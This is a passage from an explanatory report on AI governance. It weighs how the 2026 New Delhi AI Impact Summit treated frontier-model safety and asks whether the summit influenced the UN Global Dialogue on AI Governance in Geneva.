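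These harms are real and probably more familiar to most Indians than anything discussed at Bletchley, but they come mainly from unreliable or badly supervised systems in ordinary use. In 2023, governments singled out the risk that the most capable models might do catastrophic damage, through misuse or by accident. Rishi Sunak, who hosted Bletchley as British prime minister, made the clearest link back to that concern. In his New Delhi speech he praised the testing of frontier models before release, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak*. He also spoke at length about India's prospects for adopting AI.

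The safety sessions are therefore good evidence that the New Delhi summit did not ignore safety, but they only partly answer the narrower criticism that severe risks got less attention. Groups that work on those risks were still engaging with the summit series. Bello (2026), in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, presented proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had taken part in the three earlier summits. The Trusted AI Commons is the initiative in the declaration closest to these groups' concerns, but developers of frontier models are free to ignore it.

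### From New Delhi to Geneva

Soon after the summit, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether its declarations would shape upcoming UN talks or become "ceremonial footnotes". When the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva that July, about twice as many countries sent delegations as had endorsed the declaration.

The two meetings had subjects in common, above all capacity-building, the governments' first priority, but the overlap alone doesn't prove that the New Delhi summit influenced the UN Dialogue in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025, six months before the summit, and had already put capacity-building and safe, trustworthy AI on its list of topics. Developing countries had also been asking for help with skills and computing power for years, as their speeches at GPAI's 2024 meeting show.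 India's summit gave those demands more publicity, which may have strengthened them in Geneva.

The Dialogue's format makes any influence even harder to trace. According to a United Nations transcript of the first thematic session, governments and other participants spoke after an opening discussion, and the co-chairs could then use their ideas in a summary. Delegates did not have to negotiate that summary line by line, so an idea from New Delhi could appear in it even if no government had agreed to fund it or carry it out.
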